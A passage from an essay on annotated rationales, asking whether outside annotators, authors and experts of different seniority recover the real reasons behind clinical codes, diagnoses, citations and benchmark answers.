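Li and colleagues present their longer and more numerous passages as an improvement on MDACE, which typically has one passage per code. They compare two patients with a code for long-term use of drugs that stop platelets clotting. For one, MDACE's coder marked only "plavix 75 mg". For the other, the RD-IV-10 annotator marked several mentions of Plavix, its generic name clopidogrel and aspirin, and a sentence in which the patient refuses a heart procedure. The extra mentions are useful because a model is no longer penalized for choosing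 a different mention of the same drug. The refusal is weaker evidence, since it does not show that the patient was taking anything. A professional coder needs only one adequate mention, so the sparse rationale may well be closer to how the original coder worked.

A medical degree also does not guarantee knowledge of coding rules. For example, the annotations for long-term use of anticoagulants include Plavix and aspirin. Both drugs reduce clotting, but they act on platelets, and the classification codes them separately from anticoagulants.

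Language models came closer to the annotators than standard coding models did. On 64 of the documents, the passages that Gemini 2 Flash selected had a word-level F1 of 0.30 against the annotators' passages. The 200 tokens that PLM-ICD, a trained coding model, weighted most heavily scored 0.04. Those tokens were of little use to a human reader as an explanation, but they contained much of what PLM-ICD needed for its predictions. When the researchers deleted everything else, the model lost only 10 to 25 per cent of its precision.

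### Reconstructing a diagnosis from the note

Diagnoses pose the same problem as billing codes, because a discharge summary may state a diagnosis without explaining how clinicians reached it. In *DiReCT* (2024), Bowen Wang, Jiuyang Chang and colleagues had physicians reconstruct the reasoning from the findings in a note to the final diagnosis. The dataset has 511 of these annotated notes from hospital and intensive care patients. It also includes a knowledge graph, which uses diagnostic criteria to link findings to diseases.

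Suppose a note describes a breathless patient with swollen ankles, raised BNP (a hormone the heart releases under strain) and a scan showing a weak heartbeat. The diagnosis is heart failure. An annotator can link the symptoms to a suspicion of heart failure, the blood test to a stronger suspicion and the scan to confirmation. Each link is medically sound, and a student could learn from it.

The treating clinician may have reached the diagnosis differently. She might have recognised the condition as soon as the patient walked in, or read it in a letter from his family doctor, and ordered the scan only to measure how severe it was. The reconstruction shows what would justify the diagnosis, but not the order in which she considered the evidence or which finding changed her mind.

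Knowing the final diagnosis also makes the reasoning look more direct than it was. Mehandru and colleagues criticise *DiReCT* for covering a limited range of diseases and for not capturing how emergency physicians weigh several hypotheses as evidence arrives. For example, a clinician may spend an hour investigating a suspected clot before a scan rules it out, but an annotator who knows the final diagnosis was heart failure has little reason to mention the clot. The MedCaseReasoning dataset takes its reasoning from published case reports, which have the advantage that clinicians wrote the explanations themselves, though also after the event.

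### Where radiologists look

Radiology offers a rare chance to observe experts as they decide. For *REFLACX* (2022), Ricardo Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues recorded the eye movements of five radiologists as they read chest X-rays and dictated reports. The radiologists also drew ellipses around the abnormalities. The dataset contains 3,032 readings of 2,616 images. All five radiologists read a small subset of the images, so other researchers can compare their readings.

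Each reading therefore has up to three records of the same person's judgement. The eye movements show where the radiologist looked and for how long, the ellipses show where she located the abnormality, and the report gives her conclusion in words. None of them alone is a full rationale. For example, a report might mention an enlarged heart without giving the measurement behind it, and an ellipse around the heart would not supply that measurement.

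Clinicians don't compose their eye movements for a reader, but they can look at something without using it as a reason. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe demonstrated this in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty did not notice it, and most of those had looked straight at it. A model trained to treat every long gaze as evidence would learn from some things the radiologist never noticed, along with normal areas she checked and dismissed.

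The five radiologists in *REFLACX* are still outside annotators. They read X-rays from a hospital archive, and other radiologists had already reported on those X-rays as part of the patients' care. The archive holds the original reports but does not record where the original radiologists looked. *REFLACX* can therefore show how closely the five experts resemble one another, but only their words can be compared with the original radiologist's.

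### What a clinical note is for

The treating clinician's own note is an alternative to having outside physicians reconstruct the reasoning, but it may also misrepresent that reasoning. Clinicians often write notes hours after the decision, when they know more about how the patient fared. They also write for several readers. Colleagues need to know what to do next and rarely need the abandoned hypotheses. Insurers want evidence that the care merits its price. A court may read the note years later if the patient sues, so a clinician has good reason to record that she considered a dangerous condition and ruled it out, even if she gave it little thought.

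In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), Carl Berdahl and colleagues compared the notes of nine emergency medicine residents with what observers saw and audio-recorded during 180 patient visits. The recordings confirmed 38.5 per cent of the entries in which residents said they had asked about symptoms in a particular part of the body. Observers confirmed 53.2 per cent of the physical examination entries they could check.

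The residents may have got some of their information from nurses or earlier records, so an unconfirmed entry is not necessarily false. Berdahl and colleagues also studied few physicians, all of them trainees. Still, an examination that never took place can't have been a reason for the diagnosis. An annotator who marks "abdomen soft, no tenderness" as the reason for ruling out appendicitis may be marking a phrase that a template inserted.

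Much of the text in a note isn't new, either. In *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017), Michael Wang, Raman Khanna and Nader Najafi traced the origin of every character in more than 23,000 hospital progress notes. In a typical note, clinicians had typed only 18 per cent of the text. They had copied 46 per cent from elsewhere and imported 36 per cent, for example from medication lists. Copying can be sensible, since a patient's history changes little from day to day, but a sentence that explained Monday's decision may still be in the note on Thursday, after the clinician has changed her mind.

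These studies mostly cover what clinicians did and typed, which researchers can observe, rather than what they thought. They give good reason to doubt that a note is a full or literal account of a decision, but they do not show that the stated reasons are usually wrong. A short assessment that the clinician typed herself, such as "doubt embolism, pain reproducible on pressing the chest", is probably much better evidence of her thinking than a page of imported results, but few datasets distinguish between the two.

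It is also becoming less certain who wrote a clinical note, because hospitals now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the clinician to check. A scribe can record what she said to the patient more completely than she would from memory, but it can't record what she left unsaid. If it adds a plausible reason that she didn't give and she signs the draft unchanged, that reason becomes part of her record.

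## Do readers of scientific papers recover the authors' reasons?

Readers often fail to recover an author's reasons, at least for the decision to cite an earlier paper. Citations make a good test because researchers can write to the author and ask, which they can rarely do with a judge. In a small comparison, readers picked the same reason as the author for about two in ten citations. Readers agree with one another much more when they only have to find the sentences that support a claim. But those sentences show why someone might accept the claim, and its author may have reached it for other reasons.

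### Why one paper cites another

Citation-function datasets label citations by the role the cited work plays in the citing paper. Suppose a marine biologist writes, "Ortiz measured coral growth at twelve sites." A reader would probably label the citation as background. The biologist might label it as motivation, because reading Ortiz gave her the idea for her own study. Both labels are right, the reader's as a description of the sentence and the biologist's as a description of her research, but a dataset with one label per citation can record only one of them.

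Two standard citation-intent datasets rely on outside annotators. ACL-ARC, which covers computational linguistics and has six classes, grew out of *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), in which two trained annotators labelled every citation before adjudication. *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (Cohan, Ammar and colleagues, 2019) used 850 crowdworkers for SciCite, who read the text around each citation and labelled it as background, method or comparison of results.

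Pride and Knoth (2020), in *An Authoritative Approach to Citation Classification*, asked the authors instead. They started from 26,652 papers in many disciplines and invited first authors by email to label their own citations with ACL-ARC's six classes. The 883 who took part labelled 11,233 citations, which make up the ACT dataset. The table merges the six classes of ACL-ARC and ACT into SciCite's three, so "background" includes motivation, extension and future work.

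| | ACL-ARC | SciCite | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who labelled | Specialists in the field | Crowdworkers, plus one expert for the test set | The citing papers' first authors |
| Citations | 1,941 | 11,020 | 11,233 |
| Background | 64% | 58% | 72% |
| Method | 19% | 29% | 16% |
| Comparison | 18% | 13% | 12% |

We can learn little about the annotators from the shares alone. SciCite's share for methods, for example, is high because its makers chose to include extra citations of that kind, as they told Pride and Knoth.

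Agreement among outside annotators varies. A trained expert relabelled 100 of SciCite's citations and agreed with the crowdworkers on 86 per cent, a kappa of about 0.75 if both used the classes in the dataset's overall proportions. But Cohan and colleagues had discarded citations that the crowdworkers disagreed on too much, which may be the ones where the sentence leaves the author's purpose unclear. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) used no such filter. Three of its researchers and two graduate students labelled the purpose of 998 citations, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.596.

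A single agreement figure can also be hard to calculate. For *MultiCite* (2021), nine graduate students marked every passage in which one paper discusses another and labelled the passage's purpose, so a single figure would have to cover agreement on both where the passages are and what they are for.

The original release of ACL-ARC gave no agreement figure, according to Duan and Tan (2026) in *Semantically Orthogonal Framework for Citation Classification*. Their team of graduate students relabelled the dataset under a new scheme, but Duan and Tan didn't report human agreement either, because the team's membership kept changing. Instead, they compared the human labels with those of four language models. Kappa was 0.38 to 0.43 under the old scheme and 0.61 to 0.69 under the new categories of intent.

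The new scheme is clearer but no closer to the authors' reasons for citing. Under its rules, a citation counts as "use" only if the text describes, in the past or present tense, the citing authors applying the earlier work. A student and a language model can both follow that rule without knowing why the author cited the work.

### Readers and authors on the same citations

Pride and Knoth compared the share of citations in each of six classes in ACT and ACL-ARC and found a correlation of 0.93. They concluded that authors' labels align closely with experts' labels. But the two datasets contain different papers, so the correlation can't show whether an expert and an author would give the same citation the same label. Much of the correlation comes from one class, since about half the citations in each dataset are background.

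They also found, more informatively, that authors labelled 16 per cent of their citations as motivation or extension, compared with about 9 per cent in ACL-ARC. ACL-ARC's creators had searched for extra examples of motivation, so the real difference may be larger. But it could also reflect the mix of disciplines, or the habits of the few authors who replied.

In *Readers' Perceptions of Authors' Citation Behaviour*, Willett (2013) tested whether readers could identify authors' reasons for citing. He took ten recent articles by staff of his own department, the Information School at the University of Sheffield, and asked an author of each to choose its ten most important citations and give each one a reason from a list of 18. Then 24 colleagues and research students read the articles and assigned reasons to the same citations. Most articles had four or five readers, which gave 45 author-reader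 comparisons.

On average, the reader chose the author's reason for 2.1 of the ten citations. Random choice among the 18 reasons would have matched about 0.6. In seven comparisons no reasons matched, and even five matches were rare. Yet the overall shares of the 18 reasons did not differ significantly between authors and readers. Similar totals can therefore hide disagreement about most individual citations, which is the weakness in the comparison between ACT and ACL-ARC.

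The conditions favoured the readers. They knew the field and often the author, and Willett had removed some reasons that a reader could hardly detect, such as citing a work to advertise it. When he merged the 18 reasons into ten groups, the average rose only to 2.8. It rose to 4.3 when he counted the alternative reasons that authors and readers could add, so some of the disagreement was about which of several reasons was the main one.

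Willett concluded that readers' reasons are a poor proxy for authors' reasons. His data also suggest that the list was hard to use. For the one article with six readers, each reader matched the author on an average of 2.5 citations, and each pair of readers matched on only about two. Because the readers disagreed with each other, they couldn't all have matched the author. A shorter list with clearer definitions might have raised both figures. The study also covered only ten articles in one field.

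Sometimes the author's reason is not in the text. Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026), in *MUSES*, asked corresponding authors which earlier works had most directly inspired their paper's central hypothesis or method, and received replies about 2,295 papers. They then used a classifier to check the text around each citation for signs that the paper was building on the cited work's ideas, framing or methods. Where the citing text was available, the classifier found such signs for only 7.6 per cent of the works that authors had named, compared with 1.8 per cent of other works in the same papers.

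Two people read the passages about 40 of the named works without seeing the label and found no sign of building on the work in any of them, so the classifier was not simply missing the evidence. Among papers with complete reference lists, 10.6 per cent of the works that authors named were not cited anywhere, so even an expert reader could not recover them from the paper. Authors may well have forgotten other uncited influences, because the invitation suggested up to eight works from the paper's own bibliography.

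### What models make of authors' labels

Authors' labels have also been hard for models to predict. *Overview of the 2021 SDP 3C Citation Context Classification Shared Task* (Kunnath, 2021) describes a competition on part of ACT in which the best of 22 teams reached a macro-F1 of 0.27. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Always answering "background" would have scored about 0.12. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026) reports 0.70 for trained classifiers on ACL-ARC, which has the same six classes and a similar baseline, though the test set had only 92 citations.

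A likely reason is that outside annotators and models both rely on the citation sentence, while authors work from memory. Removing that sentence lowered the score of every model Bezerra and Amancio tested. The six people who tried ACT's labelling tool on their own papers rarely needed the sentence, because the title and author of the cited work were enough to remind them why they had cited it.

But ACT also covers many more fields than ACL-ARC, and the competition's systems date from 2021. Duan and Tan trained a newer model on ACL-ARC's labels and tested it on 264 citations from ACT2, an enriched version of the competition data. It scored 0.49, almost the same as its 0.51 on ACL-ARC. If the authors' original labels were the standard for that test, as seems likely, better models can recover more of the authors' choices than the competition suggested. Authors and students have now both labeled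 those 264 citations, but they used different categories, so comparing their labels directly would first require translating between the categories.

Authors' labels can also be inaccurate. Pride and Knoth acknowledge that authors may forget why they cited a work or give the answer that looks best, and people's reports about their own reasons are fallible in general. Kunnath, Stauber and colleagues (2022) note in *ACT2* that authors are reluctant to state their real motivation for citing, and some motives are embarrassing. According to *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025), authors may cite a paper because its journal or author has a high reputation, and some cite work they have hardly engaged with. ACT's six classes don't let authors report either of these.

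### Finding the evidence for a claim

In other datasets, readers mark the evidence in a paper instead of guessing its author's purpose. Three of the best known are SciFact, Evidence Inference and QASPER.

*Fact or Fiction* (2020) introduced SciFact, whose claims come from sentences in which one paper cites another. Annotators, many of them life science students, saw one claim and the abstract of one cited paper. They decided whether the abstract supported the claim, refuted it or did neither, and marked the sentences behind their decision. No annotator checked a claim they had written. For a larger search task, *SciFact-Open* (2022) used three professional annotators with degrees in biology-related fields, who settled disagreements by discussion.

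The Evidence Inference dataset covers clinical trials. For *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), hired doctors received the full report of a trial and a prompt naming a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, such as aspirin, a placebo and the duration of headaches. They decided whether the treatment significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not significantly change the outcome, and marked a supporting passage. *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020) added annotations from 11 more doctors, bringing the total to 12,616 prompts from 3,346 articles.

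QASPER comes from *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021). One group of natural language processing practitioners wrote questions after reading only a paper's title and abstract. Another group read the whole paper, answered the questions and selected the paragraphs or tables containing the evidence.

| Dataset | Agreement on the answer | Agreement on the evidence |
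|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Kappa 0.75 | Kappa 0.71, by sentence |
| Evidence Inference | Alpha 0.88 | Another doctor checked the passages |
| QASPER | 90% on whether the paper answers the question | F1 of about 0.72, mostly by paragraph |

The evidence scores are much higher than the kappa of 0.24 between two human rights experts in RaVE, but the tasks are easier. SciFact's annotators chose from a handful of sentences in an abstract, where authors state their main findings most plainly. SciFact avoided full articles partly because earlier projects that used them had low agreement. Its score of 0.71 also excludes abstracts on which the annotators gave different verdicts. QASPER's annotators usually selected whole paragraphs, which can hide disagreement about which part of a paragraph is the evidence.

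The alphas for Evidence Inference compare doctors' answers, not the passages they marked. In a pilot, three doctors had an initial alpha of 0.58. After personal feedback on systematic problems, they could revise their answers to the same prompts, and alpha rose to 0.84. On 113 new prompts it was 0.75, so most of the improvement carried over. The question was narrow and its rules were settled, which left less room for disagreement, as with the criminal charges in *PROSLEX*.

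These rationales record why a reader would accept a claim. For a trial, those reasons may be close to the authors' own. If a report shows that headaches lasted an average of three hours with aspirin and four with a placebo, and includes a significance test, the doctor and the authors probably rely on the same numbers. But the authors may have been convinced that aspirin worked before they enrolled any patients, and the doctor would still mark the same passage.

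In SciFact, the reader can have less access to the author's reasons. Annotators found evidence for or against the claim in 63 per cent of the cited abstracts. In the other 37 per cent, the citing author may have relied on a result deep in the full text, on other papers, or on something everyone in her laboratory takes for granted. She may also have cited carelessly. An annotator who correctly marks such an abstract "no information" learns nothing about why she believed the claim.

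### Explanations by the person who set the question

Some benchmarks avoid the gap between reader and author because the person who chose the correct answer also writes the explanation. GPQA (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) contains 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The question writers, who held doctorates or were studying for them, explained why the correct option was right and the others wrong.

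Two other experts in the same field tried each question before seeing the writer's explanation. The writer could revise the question after the first expert's feedback. The experts chose the writer's answer 65 per cent of the time, or 74 per cent excluding clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields scored 34 per cent, although they could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on a question.

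The difference between 65 and 74 per cent depends on the writers' explanations. If an expert reads an explanation and sees where she went wrong, that is good evidence that the answer is correct. It shows only that the explanation is plausible, though, because a confident explanation from a colleague can also persuade someone who was right to doubt it. An expert who solved the problem alone and wrote down her own steps would have provided a better check on the reasoning.

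Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, but its check on rationales was weaker. Contributors submitted an answer and a rationale with each question. A question went to expert reviewers only if leading language models failed to give the contributor's answer. Reviewers did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes.

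Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong official answers. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. The models fail nearly all of those 50, since even a correct response is marked wrong. If they also fail a fifth of the other 950, 240 questions go through, and the share with wrong answers rises from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent before any reviewer sees them.

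In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. An AI agent compared the answers and rationales with published research, and human specialists then reviewed a sample of 150. FutureHouse estimated that published evidence directly contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

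One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, which physicists first made that year, a few atoms at a time. FutureHouse objected that chemists expect oganesson to be a solid and to react unlike a noble gas, and that estimates of terrestrial matter don't normally include synthetic elements. The writer's reasoning follows if every element in oganesson's column of the periodic table counts as a noble gas. The rationale is probably an honest account of why the writer chose the answer, but a model trained on it would learn doubtful chemistry.

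Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, which estimated expert disagreement at about 18 per cent for biology, chemistry and health, and about 15 per cent for the public questions as a whole. The two teams' figures are not directly comparable, because an expert can disagree with an answer that the literature does not contradict, and vice versa. Even the lower figure is high for an exam used to rank models by differences of a few points.

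FutureHouse then released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks, and the exam's makers announced a version they would keep revising. In 2026 a separate project, *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 of the exam's questions. It accepted about 650 unchanged, repaired more than 1,100 and marked 689 as uncertain.

In both benchmarks, a writer's misunderstanding can affect both the answer and the explanation. When it does, their consistency is not evidence that either is right.

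### Is the scientific paper a fraud?

So far, the author's stated reasons have served as the standard for judging readers. The biologist Peter Medawar questioned that standard in a 1963 radio talk, "Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?" He argued that the usual form of a paper misrepresents the thinking that led to the results, not that scientists invent the results themselves.

A conventional paper describes the methods, presents the results as if the researchers had collected them with no expectations, and then discusses what they might mean. Medawar argued that this order rests on the mistaken view that general conclusions emerge from unprejudiced observation. In practice, scientists begin with a guess, which they use to decide what to observe and which observations matter. He wanted scientists to put the discussion first and admit where their hypotheses came from.

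Laboratory notebooks support him on the main point. The historian Frederic Holmes used Hans Krebs's notebooks and long interviews with him to reconstruct the discovery of the urea cycle, by which the liver disposes of ammonia. In 1931 Krebs and a medical student, Kurt Henseleit, were adding one substance after another to slices of liver. They found that ornithine, an amino acid, greatly increased urea production, but they took months to work out that it was acting as a catalyst. A reader who marked the evidence for the cycle in their published work would find good reasons to believe in it, but would not learn that they had spent months without understanding the effect of ornithine.

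In the 1970s, the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina followed a plant protein project as it happened at a research centre in Berkeley and compared it with successive drafts of the resulting paper. The scientists' choices depended a good deal on what equipment was available and which problems looked promising, but the paper presented the work as a response to a general need. Holmes and Knorr-Cetina each studied a few scientists in great depth, so their work shows how a paper can depart from the research behind it but not how often this happens.

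The usual reply to Medawar is that a paper is meant to justify its result. Readers want to know whether to believe the result, and the order in which the authors had their ideas is irrelevant to that. On this view, omitting that order doesn't make a paper a fraud, any more than omitting the judge's first hunch makes a judgment one. The philosopher Frederick Suppe argued for this view in detail in *The Structure of a Scientific Paper* (1998), which analyzes a classic article on plate tectonics line by line. He found that much of the article's text defends its claims against specific doubts.

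The reply works for what papers leave out, but not for false statements about the evidence. In 1913 the physicist Robert Millikan published measurements of the electron's charge from 58 oil drops, and wrote that these were all the drops he had studied over 60 consecutive days. The historian Gerald Holton later examined the notebooks, which record well over a hundred drops, some with comments on whether the result was good enough to publish. Allan Franklin recalculated the charge with the excluded drops and found that it hardly changed, although Millikan's selection had made the measurements look more precise. A reader could sensibly have marked Millikan's false statement about the 60 days as a reason to trust his result.

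## Does it matter whether the annotator is a trainee or a senior expert?

Seniority matters, but familiarity with the task often matters more. With good instructions, a trainee can label simple items about as well as a junior specialist, and sometimes better than an experienced person from a neighbouring field. Much less is known about whether trainees and senior experts give different reasons, because very few studies compare their explanations rather than their labels or ratings.

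### Eight physicians and 720 explanations

*An Annotated Corpus of Textual Explanations for Clinical Decision Support* (Roller, Burchardt and colleagues, 2022) describes the Ex4CDS dataset, which contains explanations from four junior and four senior physicians. The physicians read the records of 120 kidney transplant patients. They had up to 30 minutes per patient to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, the likelihood of three events in the next 90 days: kidney rejection, kidney loss and infection. They justified each estimate in a few sentences, which produced 720 explanations.

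The explanations averaged 18.6 words or symbols, but individual physicians' averages ranged from about 9 to 28. One physician explained a risk of 90 out of 100 by writing only that it resulted from the patient's case history.

The dataset's agreement figure, a mean F1 of 0.825, compares the labels that two physicians gave to words in the completed explanations, such as condition, medication or laboratory value. It does not compare the physicians' reasons for their risk estimates. If one physician justified a low risk with "creatinine stable" and another justified the same estimate with "young donor", the two labellers could agree perfectly that the first phrase contains a laboratory value and the second a donor's age, although the two reasons have nothing in common. The labellers also started from program-generated labels, which makes agreement easier.

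Ex4CDS can show very little about seniority. Roller and colleagues distinguish juniors from seniors in a chart of average explanation lengths but draw no conclusion from it. Each group had only four people, and lengths varied threefold between individuals, so one terse physician could change a group's average substantially. The physicians also had different patients, and explanations tended to be longer when the estimated risk was high.

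Each physician assessed 15 patients unaided and another 15 after seeing a machine-learning model's estimate. Judging by these numbers, two physicians assessed each patient, one in each phase, so any difference between their reasons could come from the model's influence rather than their experience. To isolate the effect of seniority, all eight physicians would have to explain their assessments of the same patients under the same conditions. The dataset does show that physicians answering the same question can differ widely in how much they write. Roller and colleagues suspect that the ideal explanation is partly "a question of personal taste".

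### Why students may explain more than experts

Psychologists have given the same case to people at different stages of medical training. In several of these studies, students partway through their education remembered more of the case than beginners or experienced physicians did. Researchers call this the intermediate effect. This was surprising because in chess, for example, the strongest players remember the most about a position.

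In *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) tested 120 people in five groups of 24: first-year health sciences students, medical students in their second, fourth and sixth years, and internists with at least two years of experience. Everyone read a 270-word description of a man with acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves. A third of each group had three and a half minutes to read it, a third had 75 seconds and a third 30 seconds. All participants then wrote down everything they remembered, gave a diagnosis and explained the disease process behind the symptoms.

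The researchers divided the answers into propositions, which are small units of meaning such as "the murmur is diastolic". With three and a half minutes to read, all three groups of medical students recalled significantly more propositions than the internists. With 30 seconds, recall rose with expertise, because the students remembered far less while the internists' recall did not change significantly. Students also wrote longer explanations when they had more time with the case, but the internists' explanations were short regardless of the time they had.

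Schmidt and Boshuizen attribute this to "knowledge encapsulation". With practice, physicians group many details and causal links under a few broad concepts. An internist may remember that the patient was in a "septic condition", an inference that covers 26 of the 71 propositions in the text. Students have fewer such concepts, so they work through the biology step by step and remember more of the details they used. Consistent with this, the internists' recall contained five times as many of these broad concepts as the sixth-year students'.

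In a second experiment, 100 people said everything they knew about endocarditis, for either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes, and then read the case for 30 seconds. The longer warm-up helped the medical students remember more of the case but made no significant difference for the internists. Yet the internists said more during the warm-up than any other group, so they had the detailed knowledge and could produce it on request. This also counts against the objection that experts write less because they are less motivated. Schmidt and Boshuizen took more seriously the possibility that physicians are used to reporting cases in shorthand, but replied that the internists' answers also differed in content.

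#### Later challenges

The effect has not always reappeared. Five years later, *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1998) repeated most of the first experiment with four cases. Recall rose steadily with expertise, and shorter reading times reduced everyone's recall equally. The internists remembered more than internists had in the original study, for reasons the researchers could not explain. They concluded that experts can represent a case in either compressed or detailed form.

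Instructions may affect which form experts use. In *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case Recall through the Manipulation of Processing*, Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005) gave laboratory results to kidney specialists, students and novices. The specialists recalled the most only when everyone had to elaborate on each result, an instruction that increased the specialists' recall but had no effect on the other groups. When the results came with a patient's history and examination, the intermediate effect returned.

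The theory behind the effect is also less secure than the 1993 results suggest. *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect* (Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen, 2000) found that the share of broad concepts in explanations rose with expertise, even when physicians read cases from outside their specialty. But *Case representation by medical experts, intermediates and novices for laboratory data* (Verkoeijen, Rikers and colleagues, 2004) reported results only partly consistent with the theory. It called for a method other than free recall, since what people remember of a case is at best indirect evidence of how they reasoned about it. Most of this work also comes from one overlapping group of Dutch researchers.

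#### A fuller explanation from a worse diagnostician

Even if the intermediate effect depends on the task, the 1993 experiment shows that the better decision-maker doesn't always give the fuller explanation. Diagnostic accuracy rose with expertise, but explanation length did not. One fourth-year student used 42 propositions and tried to account for almost every symptom. The student blamed bacteria from a cat bite, whereas the researchers gave credit for contaminated needles in their scoring key. An internist with 11 years of experience used 10 propositions and did not mention bacteria.

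Even if all 10 of the internist's propositions had been among the student's 42, F1 would have been only 0.38 and Jaccard 0.24. A dataset maker who saw only these scores might conclude that the two disagreed about the case. If the dataset maker had chosen the more detailed text as the reference rationale, it would have been the student's.

A short explanation doesn't prove expertise either, and training a model on the internist's ten propositions would expose it to few of the steps that connect the symptoms to the disease. Dataset makers who want those steps can ask experts to spell them out, as Wimmers and colleagues did. The result may teach better than the expert's usual explanation, but it may also include steps that the expert skipped when making the diagnosis.

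### Trainees and experts on the same items

Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2023), in *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, had six people label the findings in 200 radiology reports. The reference labels were those on which at least two of three senior radiologists agreed. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient for findings that the report said were present. A coefficient of 1 is a perfect match with the reference, and 0 is no better than chance.

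| Annotator | Experience | Match with reference | Seconds per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate radiologist | 6 years | 0.77 | 98 |
| Novice radiologist | 2 years | 0.71 | 76 |
| Medical student | Final year | 0.71 | 146 |
| Novice radiographer | 3 years | 0.65 | 135 |
| Physician outside radiology | 7 years after graduation | 0.64 | 99 |
| Experienced radiographer | 15 years | 0.57 | 232 |

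The student matched the novice radiologist but took almost twice as long. The physician did worse than the student despite having far more clinical experience. The experienced radiographer, whose job is to take the images rather than interpret them, also did worse than the student. Each row is one person, so a different student might have scored higher or lower.

A London study of brain scan reports also found that a senior doctor from another specialty was a weak substitute for a neuroradiologist. Benger, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies*, trained a classifier to separate normal from abnormal reports. Its F1 was 0.90 when the training labels came from a neuroradiologist and 0.76 when they came from a neurologist with ten years of experience and six months of training for the task. Labels from a junior radiologist gave an F1 of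 0.71, but on a harder task with 12 disease categories, so that score can't be compared with the neurologist's. The test labels were a consensus of neuroradiologists, which may have favoured their colleague, and again there was only one annotator of each kind.

Trainees can improve quickly on a narrow task. In *Learning rate of students detecting and annotating pediatric wrist fractures* (Nagy, Marterer and colleagues, 2022), students drew boxes around fractures on X-rays, and specialists regularly discussed their mistakes with them. In ten days, the students' average F1 for finding fractures rose from 0.61 to 0.97, but their precision in placing the boxes did not improve in the same way. *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs* (2025) likewise reports that less experienced staff did satisfactory work on simple structures, and that experience helped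 most with complex ones.

Students who annotated *MAUD* (2023), a legal dataset about merger agreements, received 70 to 100 hours of training. Teams of three students agreed on each answer and the passage behind it, and an experienced lawyer then reviewed their work. The reviewers estimated that they agreed with the students about 80 per cent of the time, but the project did not keep the records needed to calculate the actual rate. The estimate may be too high, because a reviewer who sees a reasonable answer may accept it without considering what she would have chosen herself.

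Senior people do not necessarily agree with one another more than juniors do. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) used Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistently three groups identified issues in contracts. Alpha was 0.72 for senior lawyers, 0.77 for junior lawyers and 1.0 for staff at legal outsourcing firms. The paper suggests that experienced lawyers take more varied approaches. If so, the outsourced staff were the most consistent group but not necessarily the most accurate. Alpha also tends to rise with the number of people in a group, so small differences between groups mean little.

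Comparisons on scientific items are scarcer. In *Assessing the quality of annotations in asthma gene expression experiments*, two students re-annotated data on breast cancer samples as training for the main task. They matched the earlier annotations 79.5 and 80.9 per cent of the time, with kappas of 0.52 and 0.40. The researchers considered this good enough for the students to start on the asthma data.

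None of these comparisons tests whether a student and an expert who chose the same label did so for the same reason. *MAUD* comes closest because its reviewers checked passages as well as answers, but it reports a single approximate figure for both.

### Who should sit on a concordance panel?

Medical educators have studied a similar question, because a script concordance test takes its answer key from a panel of physicians. Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, scored 935 French students on the same 30 questions with keys from three kinds of panel. They split physicians into newer and more experienced groups at the median of five years since residency. The table gives the students' median scores out of 100.

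| Panel size | Residents | Newer physicians | Experienced physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 65.4 |
| 15 | 70.1 | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| 10 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 62.5 |

The differences between neighbouring columns are all statistically significant, but with 935 students even a tiny difference would be. Peyrony and colleagues considered the differences small enough to allow less experienced physicians on panels for undergraduate exams. The choice could still matter for an individual student, because replacing experienced physicians with residents changed most students' scores by between about -4 and +11.5 points.

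The students may have scored higher against residents because they reason more like residents, or because the residents disagreed more among themselves. If 20 panel members split 10, 6 and 4 over three ratings, the second most popular rating earns 0.6 of a point. If they split 18 and 2, it earns 0.11. A divided panel therefore scores everyone more generously. Researchers would have to compare the panels' answers directly to tell the two explanations apart.

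Tests of the panels' members suggest that much of the change from student to specialist happens before training ends. In the radiation oncology test by Lambert and colleagues, residents averaged 71.2, nearly four-fifths of the way from the medical students' average to the specialists'. Residents scored about 0.7 standard deviations below specialists, while students scored about 3.4 below.

*Assessment of Emergency Medicine Residents' Clinical Reasoning* reports no significant difference between residents in different years of training. The 13 attendings scored significantly higher than residents in the first three years, but not significantly higher than fourth-year residents. Only six fourth-year residents took the test, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The attendings also had an advantage because the scoring key came from their answers.

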